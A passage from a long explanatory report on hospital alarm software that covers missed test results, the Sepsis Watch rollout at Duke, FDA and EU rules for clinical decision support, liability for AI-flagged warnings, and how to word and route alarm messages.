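She died in January 2018. The hospital's investigation concluded that she would probably have been too ill for curative treatment even in July, but that earlier care might have eased her symptoms or modestly extended her life.

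The emergency department followed the local procedure, but no procedure required the cardiologist to confirm that he had seen the result, so nobody could tell that he hadn't. An email read receipt would have made things worse by suggesting the message had got through. HSIB recommends a separate acknowledgment from the person who must take the next step, but says even this does not guarantee action.

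A clinician in this case could easily have assumed that a colleague was acting, although HSIB did not find that anyone did. The emergency consultant had passed the result on. If the letter had arrived, the GP would have read a request addressed to a cardiologist, who could have seen that the GP had a copy. HSIB notes that it becomes less clear who should follow up a test when several specialist teams look after the same patient.

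Sending a warning to more doctors can make it less likely that anyone acts on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor who is the only recipient acts on 90 percent of warnings, but each of three doctors who know that the others were told acts on only 40 percent. The chance that all three do nothing is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single doctor.

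A recommendation can go unanswered even when it specifies the action and the deadline. Stephen Rhodes, a 66-year-old delivery driver, saw his GP about shortness of breath in September 2024. Pulse's *NHSE told to review how labs flag abnormal results to GPs* reports that his blood test for heart failure showed a value of 3,473, when normal for his age was below 400. The laboratory advised a specialist assessment and a heart ultrasound within two weeks. Someone at the practice filed the results, believing they were normal, and Rhodes died after a cardiac arrest the following March.

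A GP told the inquest that the practice could receive several hundred reports a day, and suggested that the abnormal result was not on the front page or in red. The laboratory now puts abnormal results on the first page. In *Stephen Rhodes* (Siddique, 2026), the coroner addressed his concerns to NHS England and the practice. Quarry Bank Medical Centre (2026) replied that it had changed its systems. Pulse does not report whether software or a person wrote the laboratory's advice, but the wording closely resembles "cardiology consultation recommended".

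These two cases give little support to the idea that stronger wording makes people more likely to act on a warning. The radiologist's report did not include a next step, and HSIB found no evidence that this contributed to the failure. The laboratory's advice was very explicit, but it may have been hard to follow, since one GP who commented on Pulse's article put the wait for a heart failure clinic at around three months.

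HSIB found 41 serious incidents in just over 13 months in which lung cancer diagnosis was delayed after scan results went unheeded. This count is a minimum because it includes only cases that hospitals reported and a keyword search found. In a US study that HSIB cites, doctors failed to acknowledge 36 percent of abnormal imaging results, but only 4 percent of abnormal results were lost to follow-up.

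Patients can sometimes notice a finding that their doctors have missed. In 27 incidents that HSIB reviewed, telling the patient about the finding could have prevented serious harm. HSIB therefore recommended that the health service develop a way to notify patients digitally after an agreed interval, so that a clinician has the chance to explain the finding first.

This is a good argument for releasing a radiologist's finding, but a weaker one for releasing alarm text, which is often false. If the 71-year-old read "Recommend ICU admission" on her phone before anyone had checked it, she might usefully call a nurse, or she might spend the night frightened for no reason. HSIB's 27 incidents can't show which is more likely, because all of them involved findings that mattered.

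### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

At Duke, warnings from Sepsis Watch, the emergency department alarm, reached the right doctor because nurses did a good deal of work that was not part of the software. In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of how the hospital introduced the alarm, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning what people do to fit a new tool into an organization whose habits it has disrupted.

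Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* describes a hospital where emergency physicians had no time to watch another app, so rapid response nurses watched it and telephoned them about high-risk patients. The nurses worked in a different part of the hospital and often did not know the physicians. Their calls also reversed the usual chain of command, and one nurse recalled being incredulous at the plan. Some physicians considered the calls a nuisance because they did not see sepsis as a major problem in their department.

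The nurses learned when physicians were least busy and grouped several patients into a single daily call. Head nurses held pizza parties to build support among their colleagues, and project leaders reported results to senior clinicians, who then backed the program. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes a STAT report saying that this work was emotionally difficult and took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

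Saving up calls probably made physicians more willing to listen, but it could also delay treatment. Updating a score through the day is of limited use if the nurse waits until the afternoon to mention it. A nurse who waits is judging how long the patient can safely go without a doctor, and a record of scores and orders might not show that judgment. Kaiser's scores also go through remote nurses before reaching a doctor, but Kaiser assigned those nurses the job and gave them a procedure to follow.

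A hospital that bought the same software without these nurses might get much worse results. The results at Duke are also uncertain, since Hao describes the evidence of fewer deaths as anecdotal.

Elish (2018) based an early account on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation while collaborating with the team that built the tool. She later co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with its developers. These ties gave her unusual access, but they are also a reason to want independent fieldwork at another hospital. Still, her account doesn't read like promotion, since it gives much of the credit to the nurses.

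### Faults that staff did not notice

Software can also lose a message before anyone sees it. The English examples below come from patient records, prescriptions and referrals, but a hospital's alarms depend on the same kinds of systems.

In October 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), HSIB's successor, warned in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) that patients can disappear from the national referral system's worklists, which staff use to see who is waiting. According to HSSIB's *News, events and blog*, a function of the system removes the referrals without warning. The software may therefore be working as designed, in which case a routine check for technical errors could easily miss the problem.

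Hospitals can also create faults themselves. HSSIB's *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025) examined 112 earlier investigations and found 63 that involved record systems. In some of these, a hospital had adjusted the software to local needs and unknowingly introduced a risk. Staff said they had few ways to report problems and that reports often led to little action. A nurse who suspects that an alarm has stopped working may therefore have no one to report it to.

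In one case from that review, staff gave a four-year-old girl five wrong doses of a blood thinner, and National Health Executive reports that the software did not flag the error. Staff may be less careful when they expect software to catch such mistakes, so a warning system that misses an error can be more dangerous than no system.

People can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Pulse's *GP IT supplier warned software feature could pose patient safety risk* describes the death of Alan Mitchell, 88, after software automatically removed one of his medicines from his repeat prescriptions. A coroner warned the supplier, Optum, that this feature could endanger patients, but Optum disputed this.

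A lost alarm is probably harder to discover than a lost referral or prescription. A patient waiting for an appointment or medicine may eventually call to ask about it, but nobody on a ward is waiting for an alarm about a patient who seems well.

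## What law and official guidance say about review and responsibility

Device law applies to whoever makes the alarm. It determines whether a regulator examines the software before hospitals use it, but not which doctor has to read the result. Hospitals have to look to liability law and professional guidance to decide who reads it, and both are much less specific.

### The four US criteria

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device regulated by FDA. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted decision support for health professionals that meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it does not bind companies or FDA.

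Software fails the first criterion if it analyzes a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body. The FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern, so the software that produced the 71-year-old's report fails. It would still be a device if its maker changed the report's wording, for example from "Recommend ICU admission" to "please review".

But if a doctor has already read the ECG and noted signs of atrial fibrillation, that note is ordinary medical information, and software can use it without failing the first criterion. Deterioration scores are harder to classify. FDA says that vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern, but it treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern. It acknowledges a continuum between the two.

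To meet the second criterion, software must display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. FDA says software that analyzes an ECG waveform also fails this criterion.

Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction, such as "Recommend ICU admission." Shortening the text to "High risk" may not help, because FDA's examples of devices include an alert that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. A list of next steps, such as repeating the ECG or asking a cardiologist, would be more likely to meet the criterion. FDA also exempts standard order sets for admission to critical care if they meet the other criteria. A doctor who opens one of these has presumably already decided to admit the patient.

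Under the fourth criterion, the professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended users and patients, the required data, and how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show when some of the patient's data are missing. The constructed report includes none of this information. Even a full explanation would probably not satisfy the criterion, because FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is critical and urgent.

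The table applies the criteria to the constructed alarm and two invented alternatives. In the first, a language model reads only the written record and prints the same two recommendations. In the second, software reads a cardiologist's report of a non-urgent finding and lists options for follow-up.

| Criterion | ECG alarm | Language model reading the record | List of follow-up options |
|---|---|---|---|
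| 1. No analysis of images, signals or patterns | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| 2. Uses medical information | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| 3. Supports the professional without directing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 4. Allows independent review | Fails | Fails | Passes if the maker explains the basis |

A company therefore can't avoid regulation just by keeping its software away from the raw ECG. In one of FDA's examples, software combines findings already in an ECG report with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. That software meets the first two criteria but not the other two.

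### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a revised version on January 6, 2026. A January 29 reissue made only a minor correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that in 2022, FDA treated such software as a device because it did not offer a list. Under the new version, a specific output still fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could resume enforcement.

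FDA also no longer counts time-critical use under the third criterion, but still counts it under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA's Faruq and Deoras (2026). Enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion. An urgent alarm also fails the fourth, so it does not benefit from the new policy.

FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products. According to Faruq and Deoras, the software on the right in each pair fails the fourth criterion.

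| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | A pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or in the hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

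The last example on the right is the closest to the 71-year-old's report. A team planning a transplant usually has time to question a risk estimate, but a junior doctor who reads "Recommend ICU admission" at night may feel there is no time to do so.

FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, from the third criterion in 2022 to the fourth now. The agency describes two kinds of error, following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and says the bias increases when people have to act urgently. It also still considers how automated the software is. But a single, confident recommendation about a non-urgent problem can now meet the criteria more easily than before. The experiments described earlier give some reason to worry about this, since physicians who had time to read the cited evidence still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

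Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), which also covers other FDA changes that month, describes a significant shift. Cooley's description is more accurate for alarms that call for urgent care.

There is a reasonable case for the new policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that were not in the statute. The old approach to single recommendations could also make software worse. If guidelines support only one treatment, a company required to offer a list may add options that no doctor should choose, giving busy readers more text to get through.

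FDA did not ask for public comment on the changes, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes that were more than minor. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so companies may be tempted to assume that their software's recommendation is the only appropriate one. That assumption would rarely be safe in intensive care, since doctors in the French trial kept many eligible patients out of the ICU.

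### What an authorized ECG alarm may do

Software that fails the four criteria can still be sold if FDA authorizes it. In August 2023, FDA authorized Viz HCM, which searches ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. FDA's order placed the software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and created a category that similar products can use. The agency formally published the classification in September 2026.

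*FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a category of software that suggests a patient may have a single cardiovascular condition, so that someone can refer or test the patient. The software's output is not of diagnostic quality, and the software is not meant to detect abnormal heart rhythms. FDA also says that Viz HCM should not replace a full evaluation of the patient or be relied on to make or confirm a diagnosis, and that its results cannot rule out the need for follow-up.

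The authorized use is therefore a flag followed by clinical review. The constructed alarm wouldn't fit this category easily, because death from any cause is not a single condition and ICU admission goes far beyond a referral for tests. The alarm's maker would probably need separate authorization, supported by evidence for that use.

More such flags are reaching hospitals. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency in August 2026 cleared Tempus ECG-PH, notification software for pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), about nine months after receiving the application.

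Authorization is limited because FDA regulates products rather than the way doctors practice. FDA can require a warning that the software does not replace an evaluation, but it can't ensure that anyone evaluates the patient. A hospital could also turn an authorized flag into an instruction through its own protocol, as Adam Hart's hospital did with its sepsis alert.

### Generative AI and software from hospitals

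FDA may eventually pay more attention to wording. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A risk score would count as less risky than a strongly worded recommendation to act. *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), also on Mondaq, gives software that starts a set of clinical orders as an example of the fully autonomous end of the scale.

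This scale resembles the distinction between flags, recommendations and automatic actions. Under it, "High risk" and "Recommend ICU admission" could face different requirements even if the same model wrote both. This would fit the hotline experiment, in which clinicians followed recommendations more than flags. The FDA also asks how to weigh too much escalation against too little, a question with no purely technical answer.

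The paper also considers how to test software that can give different answers to similar questions. FDA suggests first testing its knowledge and safety in artificial conditions, then confirming that it works in real or realistic ones. The second stage could include running the software on live patients' data without showing anyone the results. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterward. For alarm text, that would leave hospitals to find more of the errors, and the previous section gives reasons to doubt that staff would notice them.

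None of this is policy yet. FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments were due by October 19, and FDA received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

A hospital that builds alarm software for its own patients knows those patients and can correct the software quickly, but it may also be the only organization checking whether the alarm works. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should create specific rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both treating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

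### European rules

The European Union has no close equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review independently. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An alarm about a patient's risk of dying could plausibly belong in either of the higher classes. An independent body has to assess products in all three classes before they go on sale.

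AI software that needs this kind of assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties for makers and for organizations that use the software. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 covers users, including hospitals. A hospital would have to:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
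- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

"Authority" is the most useful item on that list for this subject, because a nurse who must carry out the protocol unless a physician approves an exception could hardly count as overseeing the alarm. But the Act lets hospitals decide whether the overseer is a nurse, the attending physician or someone else, and it does not clearly require that person to approve each alarm before staff respond.

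The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, giving hospitals more time to prepare, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The August 2028 date therefore applies to the constructed ECG alarm. Emergency patient triage is among the uses with the earlier date, so a hospital that ranks emergency patients with such software should ask its supplier which date applies. The duties under the device regulation already apply.

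### Who could be liable

If the alarm contributes to an injury, the patient or her family may sue the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer. To win a negligence claim, they generally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm, though the details differ between countries. No court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility for a printed recommendation of ICU admission, so lawyers would probably argue from older cases about doctors, hospitals and medical products.

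Suppose the junior doctor sends the comfortable 71-year-old to intensive care because of the report, and she gets a serious infection from a tube in a vein. Or suppose the alarm is right, nobody goes to see her, and she dies of internal bleeding.

| Possible defendant | Wrong recommendation followed | Correct recommendation ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Admitted her without checking whether she needed intensive care | Knew about the alarm and did not assess her in time |
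| Hospital | Told staff to follow the alarm, or introduced it without adequate testing | Gave the alarm no clear recipient, or buried it among false ones |
| Manufacturer | Sold software with a faulty design or inadequate warnings | Little to answer for, unless the software hid or delayed the alarm |

In the first version, the printed line would not automatically excuse the doctor. A court would probably compare the doctor with a reasonably careful colleague who had the same patient and information. The manufacturer could cite its instructions, especially if they said the software does not replace an evaluation. The hospital's position would depend partly on whether its protocol left the doctor free to disagree.

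In the second version, the family would have a dated record of a warning that nobody answered, but they would still need to show that a prompt response would probably have saved her. The doctor could reply that nine earlier alarms had been false. That would explain a slow response better than it would explain no response, and it may strengthen the case against the hospital for allowing so many false alarms.

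*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (Illinois Supreme Court, 1965) is a useful precedent for claims against hospitals. A young man lost his broken leg after the cast cut off its circulation. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital and accepted that the hospital could be liable for not having enough trained nurses to recognize the danger and for not requiring a consultation. The case didn't involve software, but the failure was similar to an unanswered alarm. By analogy, a hospital could have its own duty to make sure that warnings reach someone who can act.

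FDA clearance is usually not a complete defense for manufacturers. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker that FDA had cleared based on its similarity to an earlier device. Many class II products reach the market by the same route. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, an injured patient must prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

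Experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring a correct alarm increases a doctor's legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave US adults a description of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share rose to about 73 percent when AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but was about 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient when told how often the software was wrong, so a hospital's records of false alarms could be important evidence for the doctor.

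Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI system's advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not reduce that risk in the same way. In both experiments, people read short descriptions and answered without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

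These results give doctors an incentive to follow alarms even when they have doubts. A missed emergency leaves an obvious injury, but few people would sue over an unnecessary night in the ICU, which often leaves them with only a bill and lost sleep. A patient who waited in the emergency department because that bed was taken may never learn why. A doctor who thinks mainly about lawsuits would therefore admit too many patients to the ICU.

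### Is the clinician always responsible?

Professional bodies tend to place final responsibility on clinicians. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It expects them to have a medical reason for following the advice and to document their reasons if they depart from it. The American Nurses Association also holds that nurses remain accountable for their practice when they use AI.

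Other guidance gives hospitals more of the work. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on governance, staff training, monitoring and the reporting of safety problems. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires health organizations to assess the clinical risks of the IT systems they introduce and to appoint a clinical safety officer. These documents assign responsibility for the software as a whole, but they do not specify who should go to the 71-year-old's bedside.

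The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that the software can only advise, and a licensed clinician decides whether the patient goes to the ICU. Doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory results and scans that they did not produce. Patients also benefit when one person clearly has to act, as the cardiologist's unread email showed. If doctors could blame the software for every bad decision, they would have less reason to check it.

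However, the argument holds only if the clinician was able to decide, which requires time to assess the patient, enough information to judge the advice, and authority to refuse it. The clinician may not have had that time. FDA regulates urgent alarms partly because professionals are unlikely to have time to review them independently, yet it authorizes ECG alarms on the condition that nobody relies on them for a diagnosis. Both positions make sense for regulating a product, but together they can leave a doctor responsible for a review that the hospital never gave them time to do.

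Doctors also often lack the information to check a result. The Swedish doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation could look at the ECG themselves, but a doctor given a percentile for the risk of death has no waveform feature to check it against, and may not know how often the model is wrong on that ward. It is reasonable to expect the doctor to examine the patient, but not to discover a hidden fault in the model.

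The nurses' accounts show what can happen when nurses lack the authority to decide. If Hart had given the fluids as the charge nurse told him to and they had harmed his patient, his license would have made him look like the decision-maker, even though he had tried to decide against them. He might still have carried some of the blame, because nurses have a professional duty to object to a dangerous order, but it would be hard to defend giving him all of it.

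The Federation's wording also fits alarms poorly because it refers to physicians who choose to use AI. The hospital or the vendor, not the attending surgeon, chose to have a prediction of death printed on a routine ECG.

A fairer rule would hold clinicians responsible for the parts of the decision they could control. They should answer for ignoring an alarm that reached them, or for admitting a patient without examining her when they had time. The hospital should answer for an alarm with no recipient, a protocol that penalizes disagreement, or a workload that makes review impossible. The manufacturer should answer for errors that nobody at the bedside could have detected. Borderline cases will cause disputes, particularly about how much time is enough, but a hospital can settle many of them in advance by recording who received the alarm, what they could see and whether they were free to say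 no.

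## How to write, route and answer alarm text

A hospital can build much of that record into the alarm. The 71-year-old's report currently reads "High risk. Recommend ICU admission and cardiology consultation." The table replaces those words with eight short lines. The times and numbers are fictional, and a hospital would use its own.

| Line | New wording | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | ECG at 14:00: computer estimate of high risk of death within 90 days. No cause identified. | Evidence from one trial and one experiment |
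| Probability | Of 100 inpatients here with a similar score, about 20 died within 90 days. | Judgment |
| Not seen | The software analyzed only the ECG, not vital signs, blood results, history or treatment wishes. | Judgment |
| Assessment requested | Examine the patient and compare this ECG with her last one. | Indirect evidence |
| Named role | For the surgical doctor on call. | Mostly judgment |
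| Deadline | Accept by 14:15. Examine her by 15:00. | Judgment |
| Disagreement | You may decide that her care should not change. Record your reason. | Conflicting evidence |
| Expiry | This estimate expires at 14:00 tomorrow or with her next ECG. An unanswered alarm stays open. | Judgment |

The new version keeps the warning that the Taiwanese trial tested but drops both recommendations, because clinicians in the hotline experiment followed biased advice more readily when it was worded as a recommendation than as a flag. Dropping them may also do little harm. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that directly compared versions of decision support. In the two that compared versions with and without an explicit recommendation, clinicians' adherence to good practice differed by one percentage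 point or less. Most of the 66 trials took place in outpatient clinics, so they aren't conclusive evidence for a surgical ward. But if a recommendation does have a large effect there, it will also lead more doctors to act on false alarms.

The message still needs a clear request, or a doctor may read it, agree that the patient is at risk and do nothing. "Examine the patient" is a sensible step whatever the cause. The American College of Cardiology's *AI in Health Care* describes a similar approach to heart ultrasound, in which software highlights scans that look concerning or have changed but doesn't make specific diagnostic recommendations.

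"High risk" could mean that 20 patients in 100 die or that 80 do. A number based on similar patients avoids that confusion and shows the doctor that most flagged patients survive. The line about what information the software lacked shows the doctor what a bedside visit can add. It should be short, because it would be the same on every alarm and staff will probably stop reading it after a few weeks.

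How the message arrives may matter more than its wording. In three of the trials that Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed, adherence was a median of 22 percentage points higher when software delivered advice automatically than when clinicians had to request it, although this evidence is of low certainty. A line on a report that someone has to open is closer to advice on request. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials and found that systems were less likely to succeed if they displayed advice inside the electronic record or ordering system (odds ratio 0.37). One possible reason is that each prompt competes with many others. Both results favor a message to one doctor's phone over another pop-up, but the systems that Roshanov and colleagues compared may also have differed in other ways.

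The evidence on making doctors give a reason for disagreeing is contradictory. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems with this requirement had 11 times the odds of success (confidence interval about 2 to 64). In the best direct comparison in the other review, requiring a response changed adherence by 0.1 percentage points. Reasons are still worth recording, because the hospital can use them to learn why its alarms fail. However, a tired doctor may accept bad advice to avoid typing. A hospital can reduce that risk by requiring one line from everyone, including doctors who accept the alarm and request an ICU bed.

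Disagreeing with an alert should not be much harder than that. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors against prescribing a certain antibiotic with warfarin, a blood thinner. To continue, the doctor had to certify a particular diagnosis or contact the pharmacist. Doctors dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when a pharmacist phoned them with the same warning. But the researchers stopped the trial because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

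The expiry time is necessary because the software has analyzed only one recording. According to *A.1 General guidance*, which explains the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, alarm signals should indicate both the onset and the continuing presence of a problem. A bedside monitor can do this because it measures continuously, but an ECG report can't show whether a problem is still present. Without an expiry time, "high risk" could stay in the woman's record for years.

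### Design frameworks

Two published frameworks can help a hospital notice what an alarm lacks. One, the "five rights" of decision support, calls for the right information to reach the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. Ohio State University's *Designing Effective EHR Alerts* traces the model to work on medication in 2009, and the US government guide *Tasks for CDS implementation* recommends it for planning decision support in general. The original line on the 71-year-old's report names no addressee, so it clearly fails on the person, and it probably fails on the channel and time too. The model doesn't cover what happens when the right person fails to answer, so the rewritten alarm needs a deadline and a second recipient.

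*The GUIDES checklist* (Van de Velde, Kunnamo and colleagues, 2018) is more detailed. It draws on 71 papers and the opinions of 49 experts, and lists 16 factors in four groups: the context, the content of the advice, the computer system, and how the hospital introduces it. The experts ranked trustworthy, evidence-based content most important. Other high-ranking factors were relevant and accurate advice, a fit with the existing workload, and whether decision support can achieve the intended goal.

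That last factor is a serious problem for "Recommend ICU admission". No trial has shown that sending patients to intensive care based on an ECG score helps them, and better wording cannot make up for that. A hospital team that used the checklist properly would probably have removed the recommendation before discussing its format.

The checklist doesn't specify how accurate an alarm must be or how many alarms are too many. When six researchers used it to rate published trials, their agreement was generally poor, partly because the trial reports left out necessary details. Its creators acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence that using it makes decision support more successful. Hospitals also shouldn't expect too much from good design. Across 122 studies cited in *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, decision support raised the share of patients who received the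 desired care by only 5.8 percentage points.

### Text from a language model

If a language model writes part of the message, the hospital can still control the wording of the urgent instruction. The model would choose from a few approved phrases, such as "Examine the patient within one hour", and the software would block any other instruction. Below that phrase, the model could summarize relevant facts from the record, for example a fall in hemoglobin from 12.1 to 9.4 since the patient's operation.

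Each fact should link to the entry it came from, so that the doctor can check it in a few seconds. Software can confirm that the entry exists, belongs to this patient and contains the same number. It is much harder to confirm that the fact supports the advice, and physicians in the CORA study often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

The American College of Cardiology's guide advises clinicians to review AI-written visit notes and correct hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents. Alarm summaries need the same check, but an urgent alarm can't wait for a signature. In our judgment, the alarm's fixed phrase can go out immediately, while the summary goes separately and only to the doctor who examines the patient, with a label saying that nobody has checked it. The summary enters the permanent record and the patient's portal only after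 that doctor signs it.

### Who should act first

The bedside nurse is usually the person closest to the patient. The nurse can measure the patient's blood pressure within minutes and may remember how the patient looked an hour earlier. However, nurses usually can't order the tests or treatment a patient might need, so a nurse who receives an alarm often has to call a doctor, and sometimes argue with them.

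The responsible clinician can order treatment, and knows why the woman is in the hospital and what care she would want. Australian guidance favors starting with the patient's own staff. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Consensus Statement* (2017) advises hospitals to promote effective action by ward clinicians and the attending doctor or team, including calls for emergency help when necessary. The main objection is that the attending surgeon may not be available. Sending the alarm to the doctor who covers the surgeon's patients largely solves this, though that doctor knows the patient less well.

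A rapid response team has the skills for a real emergency and is used to treating patients it doesn't know. But if most of its calls are false alarms, it will spend hours with stable patients while sicker ones wait. Ward doctors may also get less practice at caring for deteriorating patients.

A remote reviewer can spare the ward many interruptions by checking the record first, and should become good at it by doing the same job all day. But a remote reviewer can't see that a patient is gray and sweating, and the extra step costs money and takes time. Duke University's health system uses a compromise at its Raleigh hospital. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a rounding nurse checks the chart and then briefly assesses the patient in person. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. For less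 immediate concerns, the nurse tells the first-call physician and the bedside nurse. The rounding nurse also writes a note and checks on the patient over the next 24 hours.

The strongest argument for an automatic order, as in the palliative care trials, is that it works even if nobody reads the alarm. But the order commits a specialist's time or a bed before anyone has examined the patient, and a clinician's failure to respond counts as agreement.

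The surgical doctor on call is probably the best person to receive the 71-year-old's alarm first, with the ward nurse taking vital signs immediately and the rapid response team as a backup. Her alarm concerns a risk over 90 days, so an hour's wait is acceptable if her vital signs are normal. At a hospital where one junior doctor covers 100 patients at night, a rapid response nurse with no regular patients would be a safer choice. The deployments described earlier do not show how much the recipient alone matters, so hospitals have to choose mainly on staffing and common sense.

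### When software may act without asking

The main advantage of letting software act immediately is that it saves the time a person would take to review the alarm. The main disadvantage is that the software also acts on false alarms. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are correct, *D* the harm that waiting for a review does to a patient who needs the action, and *C* the harm of taking the action unnecessarily, including harm to other patients. Automatic action is better when:

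*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This assumes that the reviewer decides correctly, and it leaves out the burden of the review itself. If one alarm in five is correct, automation is worthwhile only when the harm from waiting (*D*) is more than four times the harm from an unnecessary action (*C*). *D* depends on urgency. *C* depends on how easily staff can reverse the action and what it uses up before they do.

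*C* is perhaps ten minutes of a doctor's time for an unnecessary summons, and far higher for an unnecessary ICU transfer. If one alarm in five is correct, summoning a doctor to every alarm takes 50 minutes of review for each correct alarm. Transferring every patient would fill four ICU beds unnecessarily for each correct transfer. At the Ontario hospital's prices, those four beds would cost about $10,800 a day more than four ward beds.

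Cardiac arrest is the clearest case for automatic notification. *Subclause 6.1.2*, another explanation of the medical alarm standard, bases an alarm's priority mainly on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would begin. Its "immediate" category is for problems likely to cause injury or death within seconds to several minutes. Examples include asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity, and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood. Waiting ten minutes for a review could kill such a patient, so a monitor should call the team directly. A loose electrode can look like asystole, but that mistake only sends the team on a short, unnecessary trip, because they still check the patient before starting treatment.

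When the software detects a suspected heart attack, it should send the ECG straight to an emergency physician, who can read it almost immediately and then call in the catheterization team. Calling in the team automatically would save a few minutes, which matter in a heart attack. But in the earlier example, with two false alarms for every real heart attack, it would also bring in the team unnecessarily twice for each patient who needed the procedure. A hospital with much more accurate software, or with slow physician review, could reasonably choose to call in the team automatically.

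A weak heart in a comfortable patient is a chronic finding, and the drugs for it work over months. Waiting until morning does the patient almost no harm, so the finding does not need a phone alert at night, let alone an automatic consultation. It should go on the day team's task list, with a deadline before the patient goes home.

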